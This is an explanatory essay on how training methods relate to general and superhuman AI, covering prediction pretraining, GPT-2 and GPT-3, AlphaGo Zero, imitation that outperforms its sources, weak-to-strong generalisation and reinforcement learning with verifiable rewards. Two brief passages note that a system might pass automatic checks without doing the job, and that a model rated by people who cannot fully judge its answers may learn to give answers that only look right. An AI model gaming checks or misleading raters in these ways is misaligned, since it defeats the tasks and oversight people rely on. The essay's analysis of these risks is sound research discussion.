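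These were judgments rather than experimental results, and Marcus and LeCun made them before the current language models existed. Machine learning may well be necessary for strong AI, but it isn't unique to strong AI, because AlphaGo, a weak AI, used it too.

### Should a definition mention the method at all?

No experiment can refute a definition of "strong AI" as AI that learned without labels, but that definition would make the customer-sorting program a strong AI. It would also put K2-Horizon's base model and its imaginary hand-labelled twin in different categories, even though they have the same parameters and would give the same answers to every question.

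Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who proposed the *Levels of AGI* framework in *Position*, recommend defining AGI by capabilities rather than processes, by which they mainly mean what goes on inside a system, such as whether it thinks as people do or is conscious. They argue that what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and more important for judging its effects. Both reasons also apply to training. An employer can test whether a system can do the accounts by giving it some to do, and its mistakes will do the same harm however it was trained.

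Guesses about which processes are essential have also been wrong. Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI required brain-like complexity, but Morris and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, have succeeded without learning in a human-like way. Their table also groups together systems that were built in very different ways. Deep Blue, which used hand-written chess knowledge, is in the same cell as AlphaGo, which learned from human games and from playing against itself. AlphaFold, which learned from protein structures that scientists had determined in laboratories, shares a cell with AlphaZero.

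Another reason to leave the training method out of the definitions is that its role is an empirical question. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, observe that whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results is an open empirical question. They consider it bad practice to settle such questions by definition. The same reasoning applies to training. If "strong AI" meant AI that learned without labels, nobody could discover a strong AI that had learned from labelled examples, no matter what it could do.

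Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, however, don't fully accept the focus on capabilities. They think the choice reflects values, since someone must decide which results are useful and to whom, and that it influences which research gets funded. They cite a researcher who knew of no grants available in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI. They also cite the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who argues that lessons from human cognition could lead to more effective AI. These seem like good reasons to study processes, but researchers can study how a system works without making that part of the definition of AGI.

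A better reason to consider the training method is that tests cover only a small part of what a system might encounter. Suppose two programs get full marks for adding three-digit numbers. One carries digits from column to column, and the other looks up each answer in a table of all the three-digit sums. With four-digit numbers, the first program still works and the second fails. The original test doesn't reveal this difference, but anyone who knows how the two programs were made could predict it.

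*Policy Distillation* deals with a real case of this problem. Many Atari games unfold in nearly the same way every time, so a network could score highly by memorising sequences of moves from a few starting points. Researchers therefore start games from positions taken from human experts' play, which a network can't handle just by repeating a memorised sequence.

Knowing how a dangerous system was trained can be very important, because nobody can safely find out how it would run a country's power grid by letting it try. If its developers rewarded it only for passing automatic checks, that is a reason to look for situations where it could pass the checks without doing the job. Concerns like this may partly explain why some laws and risk analyses name a training method.

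I think this argument shows that the training method can be evidence about a system's capabilities, not that it belongs in the definition. Family history helps a doctor assess whether a patient has heart disease, but a patient without that history can still have the disease. A definition based on ability also already covers untested tasks, just as the ability to add includes sums that aren't on the test. If people estimate a system's ability from how it learned and turn out to be wrong, they should change the estimate and not the category.

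A label such as "supervised" is also usually weak evidence of what a network has learned. Supervised learning could produce a network that adds properly or one that has memorised the answers, depending on which sums it was trained on and how many parameters it had. Looking inside the trained network would be more informative. Morris and colleagues say in a footnote that research on the mechanisms inside AI models may eventually make it possible to measure processes, and that such measures may be relevant to future definitions of AGI.

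None of these arguments rules out the possibility that a training method limits a system's capability or contributes to it. Testing either claim requires comparing systems that learned in different ways.

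## From narrow to general: what prediction training contributes

The broadest AI systems so far all started by learning to predict the next token of a text, which sounds like a very narrow task. They can also add, translate and summarise, which is surprising because a network trained on chess learns only chess.

### What good prediction requires

During pretraining, the algorithm minimises the average loss per token. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, this average is:

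L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to N

In the sentence "Three tickets at 7 pounds each cost 21 pounds", grammar is enough to predict that a number follows "cost", but not which number. A model that gives every whole number from 1 to 100 the same probability, 0.01, has a loss of 4.61 on "21". A model that can multiply might give "21" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. If each word or number counts as one token and both models average a loss of 2.0 on the other eight, L is 2.29 for the first model and 1.79 for the second. Predicting the last word of "The Titanic sank in 1912" similarly requires a fact, the year of the sinking.

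Training therefore favours any knowledge or skill that makes some token easier to predict, even though nobody has listed those skills. The benefit is often tiny. If one token in 100,000 depends on multiplication, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by less than 0.0001. The objective also gives every token equal weight, however much it matters to people, so the number of milligrams in a prescription counts no more than the choice between "big" and "large".

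A low loss doesn't reveal whether the model has learned to multiply or has only memorised that three sevens are 21.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Before 2019, developers usually trained a language system on labelled examples of a single task. The two most ambitious attempts to train one system on several tasks had used 10 and 17 pairs of datasets and objectives. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that ordinary web pages contain demonstrations of many tasks. For example, a news article may quote a politician in French and continue with "which translates as", so a model that correctly predicts the next words has translated the quotation.

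A model that perfectly predicts a whole text also perfectly predicts the answers in it, so in principle nobody needs to mark which words are the answers. In preliminary experiments, however, models learned tasks much more slowly this way than from explicit supervision.

The model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about 8 million web pages. Radford and colleagues tested it on tasks without any further training:

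- It had to predict the last word of passages that people can complete only with at least 50 tokens of context. It got 63% right, against 46% for a version with 117 million parameters and 59% for the best earlier system.
- On questions about a document, it scored 55 on a scale where people score 89. That matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples.
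- To get a summary, the researchers typed "TL;DR:" after a news article. The results scored barely better than three random sentences from the article, and without this cue they scored worse.
- It answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, though this was 5.3 times as many as the smallest version. Radford, who had considered himself good at trivia, reports getting 17 out of 100 and then admits that it was really 14.

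GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether it could pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without changing its parameters. They gave it an instruction alone, an instruction with one example, or as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100.

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
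| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia questions | 64% | 68% | 71% |
| Analogies from a US college entrance exam | 54% | 59% | 65% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8% | 45% | 67% |
| Reversing the letters of a word | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

College applicants averaged 57% on the analogies. The stray-symbol task is the most interesting case. Web pages are unlikely to contain it and GPT-3 could rarely do it from the instruction alone, so the model seems to have learned it from the examples in the prompt. However, GPT-3 must have learned translation during pretraining, and Brown and colleagues could not determine how much of its success on other tasks came from learning them from the prompt and how much from recognising something familiar.

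A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, while the full model solved 80%. The jump looks less sudden when accuracy is measured per digit. If a sum has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, 10% accuracy on whole sums corresponds to about 46% on each digit, and 80% corresponds to about 93%. Genewein and colleagues mention research suggesting that at least some apparent leaps in ability come from the choice of measure. Either way, GPT-3 learned to add without anyone setting out to teach it, so developers who train on a broad body of text can't assume that a dangerous skill will be missing just because they didn't try to teach it.

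Both models are now of historical interest. Brown and colleagues expected pure prediction to reach its limits, and suggested learning the objective from people, adding reinforcement learning and training on images. Developers have since done all three. Users can now type a request without giving examples, and the model can write out its reasoning or run a program to do arithmetic. GPT models have gone from failing to reverse a word, with GPT-3, to formalising a proof about fluid flow, with GPT-6 Astra.

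### Is language a task that contains all the others?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued in 2023 that AI had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They based this on the ability of language models to do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. In an interview with Musser, Agüera y Arcas suggested a reason, which is that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase resembles a term from computer science, where a problem is "complete" for a class if a method for solving it can be adapted to solve every other problem in the class. The argument goes roughly like this:

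1. To predict text well, a model needs the knowledge and skills that the text depends on, and not just grammar.
2. People write about nearly every kind of mental work, so predicting all of their text well requires nearly every mental skill.
3. A language model's reasoning isn't separate from its language, so it can use these skills on any task that somebody describes in words.
4. A model that masters language can therefore do an open-ended range of tasks.

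Musser raises the objection that language is a distinct faculty in people. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. The objection also seems to address the wrong claim, because these patients show that a mind can reason without language, whereas the argument is only that a system can't master text prediction without learning to reason.

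The first two steps are more doubtful. They are convincing for a perfect predictor, but real models are imperfect, and a model can lower its loss a great deal by learning style and common phrases before it reasons about anything. Text also leaves out what everybody knows. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, perhaps because few people write the answer down. Nobody has proved that language is "complete" in anything like the mathematical sense. The argument is a good reason to expect broad abilities from predicting text, but it doesn't show that those abilities have no gaps.

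### Prediction as compression

Genewein and colleagues discuss a more mathematical argument, based on the fact that any predictor can serve as a compressor. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a model with a lower loss can compress the same text into a smaller file. In the ticket example, storing the "21" takes 0.15 bits with the model that can multiply and 6.6 bits with the other model.

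Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text. Chinchilla compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a common image format. It compressed recordings of speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a common audio format. The result suggests that a model can learn something from text that helps with very different data. Chinchilla isn't a practical way to send photographs, though, because the recipient would need a copy of the model, which takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

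The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, AIXI's way of predicting the world, which combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter ones more weight. The argument connects pretraining to this ideal:

1. A large model that minimises its loss on data from many sources learns to infer from the context which kind of source it is facing, and to predict accordingly.
2. With sources of every computable kind, a big enough model and good enough training, the result would approach Solomonoff induction.
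3. The internet contains text from an enormous variety of sources, so pretraining is a limited approximation of this ideal that improves with scale.
4. AIXI consists of such a predictor together with planning.
5. Pretraining with planning added could therefore go a long way towards general intelligence.

Genewein and colleagues say their theoretical arguments for the current approach are neither complete nor conclusive. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes the third step. A low loss shows that a model has found statistical patterns, but not that it weighs possible programs by their length. For example, the digits of π look random, so ordinary compression software can do little except pack them efficiently, but a very short program can print any number of them.

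Even a model that approximated Solomonoff induction might do badly in a particular environment. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) compares the ideal predictor with one whose expected loss, averaged over all environments by weight, is at most η higher. In an environment with weight w, the ideal predictor's total error is at most about ln(1/w), ignoring constant factors. The approximate predictor's total error is at most about ln(1/w) + η/w, and the paper proves that the extra term can't be improved in general.

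Suppose an environment takes 20 bits to describe, so that w is about one in a million. The ideal limit is then about 14, but if η is only 0.001, the extra term is about 1,050. A model can thus be extremely close to the ideal on average and still make many mistakes in one fairly complicated environment. Most environments that people care about take far more than 20 bits to describe.

### Broad data or real generalisation?

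A simpler explanation for the breadth of language models is that their training data is broad. Perhaps a model can do thousands of tasks because its training text included them, and it would fail at anything really new. The compression argument doesn't rule this out, because it needs broad data too. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) proves that a predictor that covers a whole class of sources will, in the long run, predict as well as any model in that class, but this guarantee doesn't extend to sources outside the class.

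Prediction training doesn't by itself make a system general. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) describes how image generators also learn by prediction. The algorithm adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict the noise. The trained network can generate images, but we wouldn't expect it to do unrelated tasks such as accounting.

GPT-3's arithmetic shows that broad data isn't the whole explanation either. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17 of them. The model's wrong answers often left out a carried 1, which also suggests that it was calculating answers rather than recalling them. But it hadn't learned to add as a schoolchild does. If it had kept its 93% accuracy per digit, it would have solved about 75% of four-digit additions, but it solved 26%. Tokenization may cause some of the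 errors, because it can split numbers in awkward places.

Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but text containing only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. Rothschild adds that today's networks do not recover Newton's laws even from extensive observations of objects that obey them. Both are good reasons to doubt that predicting text is enough for great scientific discoveries. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it is enough for human-level ability, because almost no individual could get from pre-Newtonian books to relativity either. That took many people a few centuries, and they could run experiments.

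Unfamiliar environments make a better test, because a model can't do well by repeating what it has read. Genewein and colleagues, citing two 2025 studies, say that models still struggled to make robust decisions in interactive environments. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, with suitable supporting software, completed nearly all of the games in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions. This is strong evidence that current systems can generalise to new games, but it isn't evidence that prediction alone taught them to, because OpenAI also trains its models with reinforcement learning. Practice on similar games could also have helped.

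The cleanest experiment would be to remove every trace of a skill from the pretraining data, retrain the model and see whether the skill still appeared, but this is expensive for a large model. Brown and colleagues meant to remove all the overlaps they could find between GPT-3's training text and its tests, but a bug left some in, and retraining was too expensive. Instead, they compared GPT-3's scores on the uncontaminated questions with its scores on the full tests, and most hardly differed.

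### Learning from less

Joscha Bach argues, partly on grounds of efficiency, that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need the whole internet. He told Musser that such a system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, made a similar point to Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He said that another student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, will probably have the better career.

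One reply is that evolution has already given people many abilities they would otherwise have to learn, which Sutskever accepts for vision and movement. LeCun has observed that people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice, but Sutskever remembers that at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving, and evolution may explain why. Evolution is a much weaker explanation for ability in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for people to have evolved special talents for them. Sutskever concludes that people may have a better way of learning.

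Another reply is that pretraining should be compared with evolution and childhood together, and learning from a prompt with what an adult learns in an afternoon. GPT-3 needed a vast amount of text in pretraining, but then needed only 100 examples to learn to remove stray symbols. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't make pretraining efficient, and the compression argument still faces a difficulty. Solomonoff induction makes the best possible use of data, so if models need far more data than people do, they are probably still far from it.

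A model that needs too much text to learn may still be general, just as a student who took ten years to learn French still speaks it. Inefficiency matters most where little data exists, such as for a rare disease or a new kind of machine, because a system that needs many examples will have gaps there.

### Models that stop learning

After training, a language model's parameters normally stay fixed. It can use what is in its prompt, and prompts have grown from about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 to 512,000 for K2-Horizon. But when the conversation ends, the model keeps nothing unless other software saves it. Like an employee who has to reread all their notes every morning, it could do a lot of jobs but probably wouldn't get much better at them over the years.

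Sutskever thinks that pretraining has distorted people's idea of AGI. The term caught on as a reaction to narrow programs, such as chess computers that could do nothing else. Then more pretraining made models better at nearly everything at once, so people came to imagine AGI as a finished system that can already do every job. He thinks that idea "overshot the target", because by that standard "a human being is not an AGI". People lack most knowledge and learn what they need as they go. He imagines a superintelligent fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

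Some definitions of AGI avoid this mistake. Chollet's is about learning efficiency, and *Levels of AGI* includes the ability to learn new skills. Still, Sutskever is right that a test of existing skills can miss this weakness. Three days after the interview, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

It is less clear whether fixed parameters are a basic flaw of the method. Continuing to train a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this "totally curable" and estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning,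 so he has an interest in both claims. Genewein and colleagues describe continual learning as a large open problem that many researchers are trying to solve within the current approach. If they succeed, the result would be a pretrained model with continual learning added, and fixed parameters would be a reason not to stop at pretraining rather than a reason not to start with it.

### LeCun's alternatives

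LeCun has argued for years that AI needs a world model, an internal model for predicting what would happen if it took a given action. He thinks text is a poor source for one and that systems should learn largely from video and other sensory data. A person about to pull a cup from under a stack of plates can foresee the crash without putting it into words.

This is a serious objection to relying on text but not to prediction, because a system that learns from video by predicting what happens next is also doing self-supervised learning. The disagreement is about what to predict, and whether a model of the world will emerge from predicting words. Genewein and colleagues count robust world models among the likely extensions of current methods, and note that these could emerge in training or be designed deliberately.

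LeCun also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which criticises generality as a goal. The paper questions whether people are truly general and argues that AI should specialise and aim to be superhuman in each speciality. It proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also fill gaps in what people can do.

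Specialising makes sense for many products, such as software that reads hospital scans. But a system that can learn anything important is still general in what it can learn, even if not in what it already knows. Like Sutskever's fifteen-year-old, it would need a learning process that works across many fields, and this proposal doesn't show that such a process can work without broad pretraining.

### Is prediction training necessary or sufficient?

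Prediction training isn't enough for general ability. A model that learned only to predict the moves in chess records would be narrow, and broad data doesn't fully solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues write that scaling up prediction alone won't reach AGI, and the developers of the leading models all add other kinds of training.

No one has shown that predicting text is necessary, either. People become general without reading trillions of words. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) applies the compression idea to reasoning puzzles, using a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor without pretraining. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which Genewein and colleagues describe as a generalist, learned from a very large set of computer-generated tasks in simulation. Both systems are far narrower than a language model, but they suggest that other routes to generality are possible.

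Prediction in a wider sense might be necessary for strong AI. Adaptive Agent also learned by reducing prediction errors, and Rothschild cites the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and learns from its mistakes. But this claim is much weaker than the claim that strong AI has to come from predicting human text. The evidence fits better with the view that predicting text was the first method to work. It worked because the labels cost almost nothing and people have written about nearly everything they do, and another source of data with the same advantages might work too.

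## From human level to superhuman: imitation, reinforcement learning and self-play

A language model that predicted human text perfectly would write as well as people do and make the same kinds of mistakes. If a student's essay starts from a wrong equation, the best prediction of the next line is probably whatever follows from that equation. Predicting text has given AI systems a broad range of abilities, but it isn't obvious how it could make them better than the people who wrote the text.

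### The argument for a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that it probably can't. David Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level.
2. New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are not in any human data, so a system can't get them by imitation.
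3. Rewards from human raters don't solve the problem, because a rater who can't see the value of a new idea will mark it down.
4. So a system that goes far beyond human knowledge has to learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure what its actions do in the world.

People can still supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was good. A chef's guess from reading the recipe isn't grounded, because it predicts the result instead of measuring it. Silver and Sutton also imagine that an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. Experiments could have corrected it, but more text from the same period would not have.

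The argument's conclusion is that imitation "in isolation" has not reached superhuman intelligence across many important topics and "likely cannot". People often repeat the argument without these qualifications, as if a system that learned from human data could never do anything better than a human.

The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that learning from results can make a system better than the best people, and the other is that imitation can't.

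### Learning Go without human games

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 first learned to imitate human moves and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped imitation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it started from random play, given only the rules.

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which looks at a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

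1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The network guides this search, which spends more simulations on moves that look promising.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
3. The algorithm adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its forecasts come closer to the actual result.
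4. The improved network guides the search in later games, so the search improves as well.

For each position, the loss is:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a), summed over all moves a

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost, and v is the network's forecast of z on the same scale. p(a) is the probability the network gives move a, and π(a) is the probability the search gives it. A further small term keeps the parameters from growing too large. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but the search, which looks further ahead, gives it 0.6. Training then raises the network's probability towards 0.6.

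The second half of this formula is the loss used in language-model pretraining, except that the network learns to predict the search's choices instead of the next word. In a sense, AlphaGo Zero is also an imitator, but it imitates a slightly better player, which is its own network combined with search. That player improves whenever the network does, while a fixed collection of human games does not.

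The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0 in a match. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days. The table gives the ratings from a tournament held afterwards, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time.

| Program | What it learned from | Rating |
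| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

To compare self-play with imitation, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a large set of human games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network from the three-day run. But the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within the first day of training.

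This is good evidence that predicting what people do and doing the task well are different goals. It is weaker evidence about how good imitation alone can get, because the human-trained network learned from amateur games. A network trained only on games by the best professionals might have played better, though there are far fewer of those games.

AlphaGo Master first learned from human games and used some hand-designed features, yet it beat top professionals 60–0. So starting with human data doesn't limit a system to human level if the system goes on to learn from results. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11, but Master is the more relevant precedent for language models because they also start with human data.

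As the bottom row of the table shows, AlphaGo Zero's network rates 2,130 points lower without search, well below the program that beat Lee. Even after 29 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play depends on search during the game as well as on the trained parameters.

The games also support the third premise, about human raters. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences professionals use, then increasingly replaced them with variations nobody had known. Plaat recounts that a few of AlphaGo's moves in the 2016 match greatly surprised the commentators. A professional scoring each move during training would probably have marked some of these moves down, whereas training on the final result of the game did not penalize them.

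Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied nearly the same algorithm, now called AlphaZero, to chess, shogi and Go. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days with 60 wins. Each game had its own network, so none of the three resulting superhuman systems was general.

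Board games suit this method unusually well. The program has the exact rules, so it can simulate millions of games, and every game has a definite result. Two copies of the same program are also evenly matched, so the program has something to learn at every level of skill. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and get little idea of which moves were less bad. Silver and Sutton admit that systems of this kind never moved from simulations to open-ended real-world problems.

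### Imitators that outplay their models

An imitator can beat the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They took about a billion games from Lichess and trained three models to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They excluded players rated above 1000 from the first model's training data, above 1300 from the second's and above 1500 from the third's. They did not give the models the board position or the rules. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500, above every player in their training data.

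The explanation is that the models were averaging out mistakes. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% split evenly among six bad moves. A perfect imitator would play the best move 40% of the time. But users can make the model favour its more probable choices by setting its temperature, T, below 1. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

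| Temperature | Chance of the best move | Chance of each bad move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

At a low temperature the model always does what the largest group of players would do, which amounts to taking a vote. Only low temperatures produced the improvement. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also prove that it can't happen at temperature 1 in their simplified setting, where each position goes to a randomly chosen player. If k players would earn average rewards of R₁ to R_k, a perfect imitator of the whole group earns:

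(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

An average is never higher than its highest member, so at least one player does as well as the imitator.

Voting helps only when people make different mistakes. If 55% of players fall into the same trap, a low temperature makes the model fall into it every time. This may be why the third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not beat its sources. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes many random errors, but random errors may not explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The researchers found less variety in the stronger group's moves, which fits this explanation. They also point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

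Averaging is one of three mechanisms that Abreu, Zhang and colleagues describe in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts, each with knowledge of part of it, and trained a small language model on the text the experts generated.

In one experiment, each expert got only 20% of the facts right and made random errors on the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 of the experts give the right answer, while the wrong answers are too scattered for any one of them to be as common.

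The second mechanism is selection. People tend to write more about what they know, so most text about contract law comes from people who understand it, and a model that imitates typical text on the subject ends up imitating a good lawyer. The same happens in other fields, so a model can be better than any single person across many fields without being better than the specialist in any of them.

The third mechanism is combining facts. One expert may know whom a person works for, and another may know where that employer is based. A model trained on both facts can work out where the person's employer is, although neither expert could. People have made real discoveries this way. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two groups of medical papers that nobody had linked before. One group described fish oil as making blood less viscous, and the other described unusually viscous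 blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome.

So the second premise of the ceiling argument is too strong. Some new knowledge follows from what people have already written down, and a good enough imitator might find it. The premise is more convincing for knowledge that depends on new observations. For example, existing text may not contain enough evidence to show whether an untested drug works.

### Weak teachers and strong students

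An imitator can also do better than its teacher if it knows more than the teacher to begin with. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They had a small language model, about as capable as GPT-2, label examples of a task, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on the correct labels. Their measure of success is:

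share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and GPT-4 with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the share was only about 25%, but adding a loss term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised it to nearly 80%. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

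GPT-4 had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, so it needed the labels only to learn which task to do. Suppose somebody with poor French asks a native speaker to sort sentences into polite and rude, and gives 50 labelled examples, ten of them wrong. The native speaker will see what is wanted and ignore the errors. Consistent with this, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. But with unlimited labels and enough training, a student would learn to reproduce the mistakes too. In some experiments, the student's accuracy started to fall before it had gone through the labels once.

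These results show that the quality of the labels doesn't by itself limit how well a model can perform. They don't show that a model can pass the human level, since GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do all of these tasks. Burns and colleagues mention this as one reason their experiment is easier than the real problem.

The 10% is the most worrying figure. Weak supervision worked worst for predicting people's preferences, which is how developers produce a reward when there is no automatic check. If people rate answers they can't fully judge, a capable model may learn to give answers that look right to them.

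### Do verifiable rewards add ability?

Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards seems to do for language models what self-play did for AlphaGo Zero, with an automatic check replacing the game's result. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for writing proofs that a computer can check. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. It then reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

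Researchers disagree about what the model learns this way. It may gain new abilities, or it may only become more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. To distinguish the two, they give a model many tries at each problem and calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

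Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on a test. After RL, it has a 90% chance of solving six out of ten problems and no chance of solving the rest.

| | One try | 256 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 2% | 99.4% |
| Model after RL | 54% | 60% |

With one try, the trained model is 27 times better, but with 46 or more tries, the base model solves more of the problems. RL has arguably made this model much more useful while narrowing what it can do.

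Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a less extreme version of this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested several families of models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when k, the number of tries, was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them when k was in the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 tries.

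A model with enough tries can also be right by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems the models had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems in one set, at least one try used correct reasoning. Results were similar in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

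They also looked at distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the worked answers of a stronger one. This extended the range of problems the model could solve, whereas RL mostly hadn't. These results are roughly the opposite of what the ceiling argument would suggest. But distillation requires a stronger model to imitate, so it can't explain how the best model got its abilities.

In the main reply, *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles, with measures to stop it from narrowing to a few approaches. The trained model could solve some kinds of problem that the starting model failed on no matter how many tries it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics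 tests, where the starting model was already good, the trained model could solve the same range of problems or a narrower one.

Both sides could be right, because RL can only reinforce successes that occur. Suppose a model tries each problem 16 times. If its chance per try is 2%, it will succeed at least once on 28% of the problems. If the chance is 0.01%, it will succeed on about one in 600 and learn almost nothing from the rest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point, and adds that the problems without any successes are those at the edge of the model's ability. It proposes a curriculum that starts with easier problems. Practising on these may raise the model's chance on harder ones from 0.01% to 2%, after which RL can work on those too. AlphaGo Zero's self-play provided a curriculum automatically, because its opponent was always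 as good as it was.

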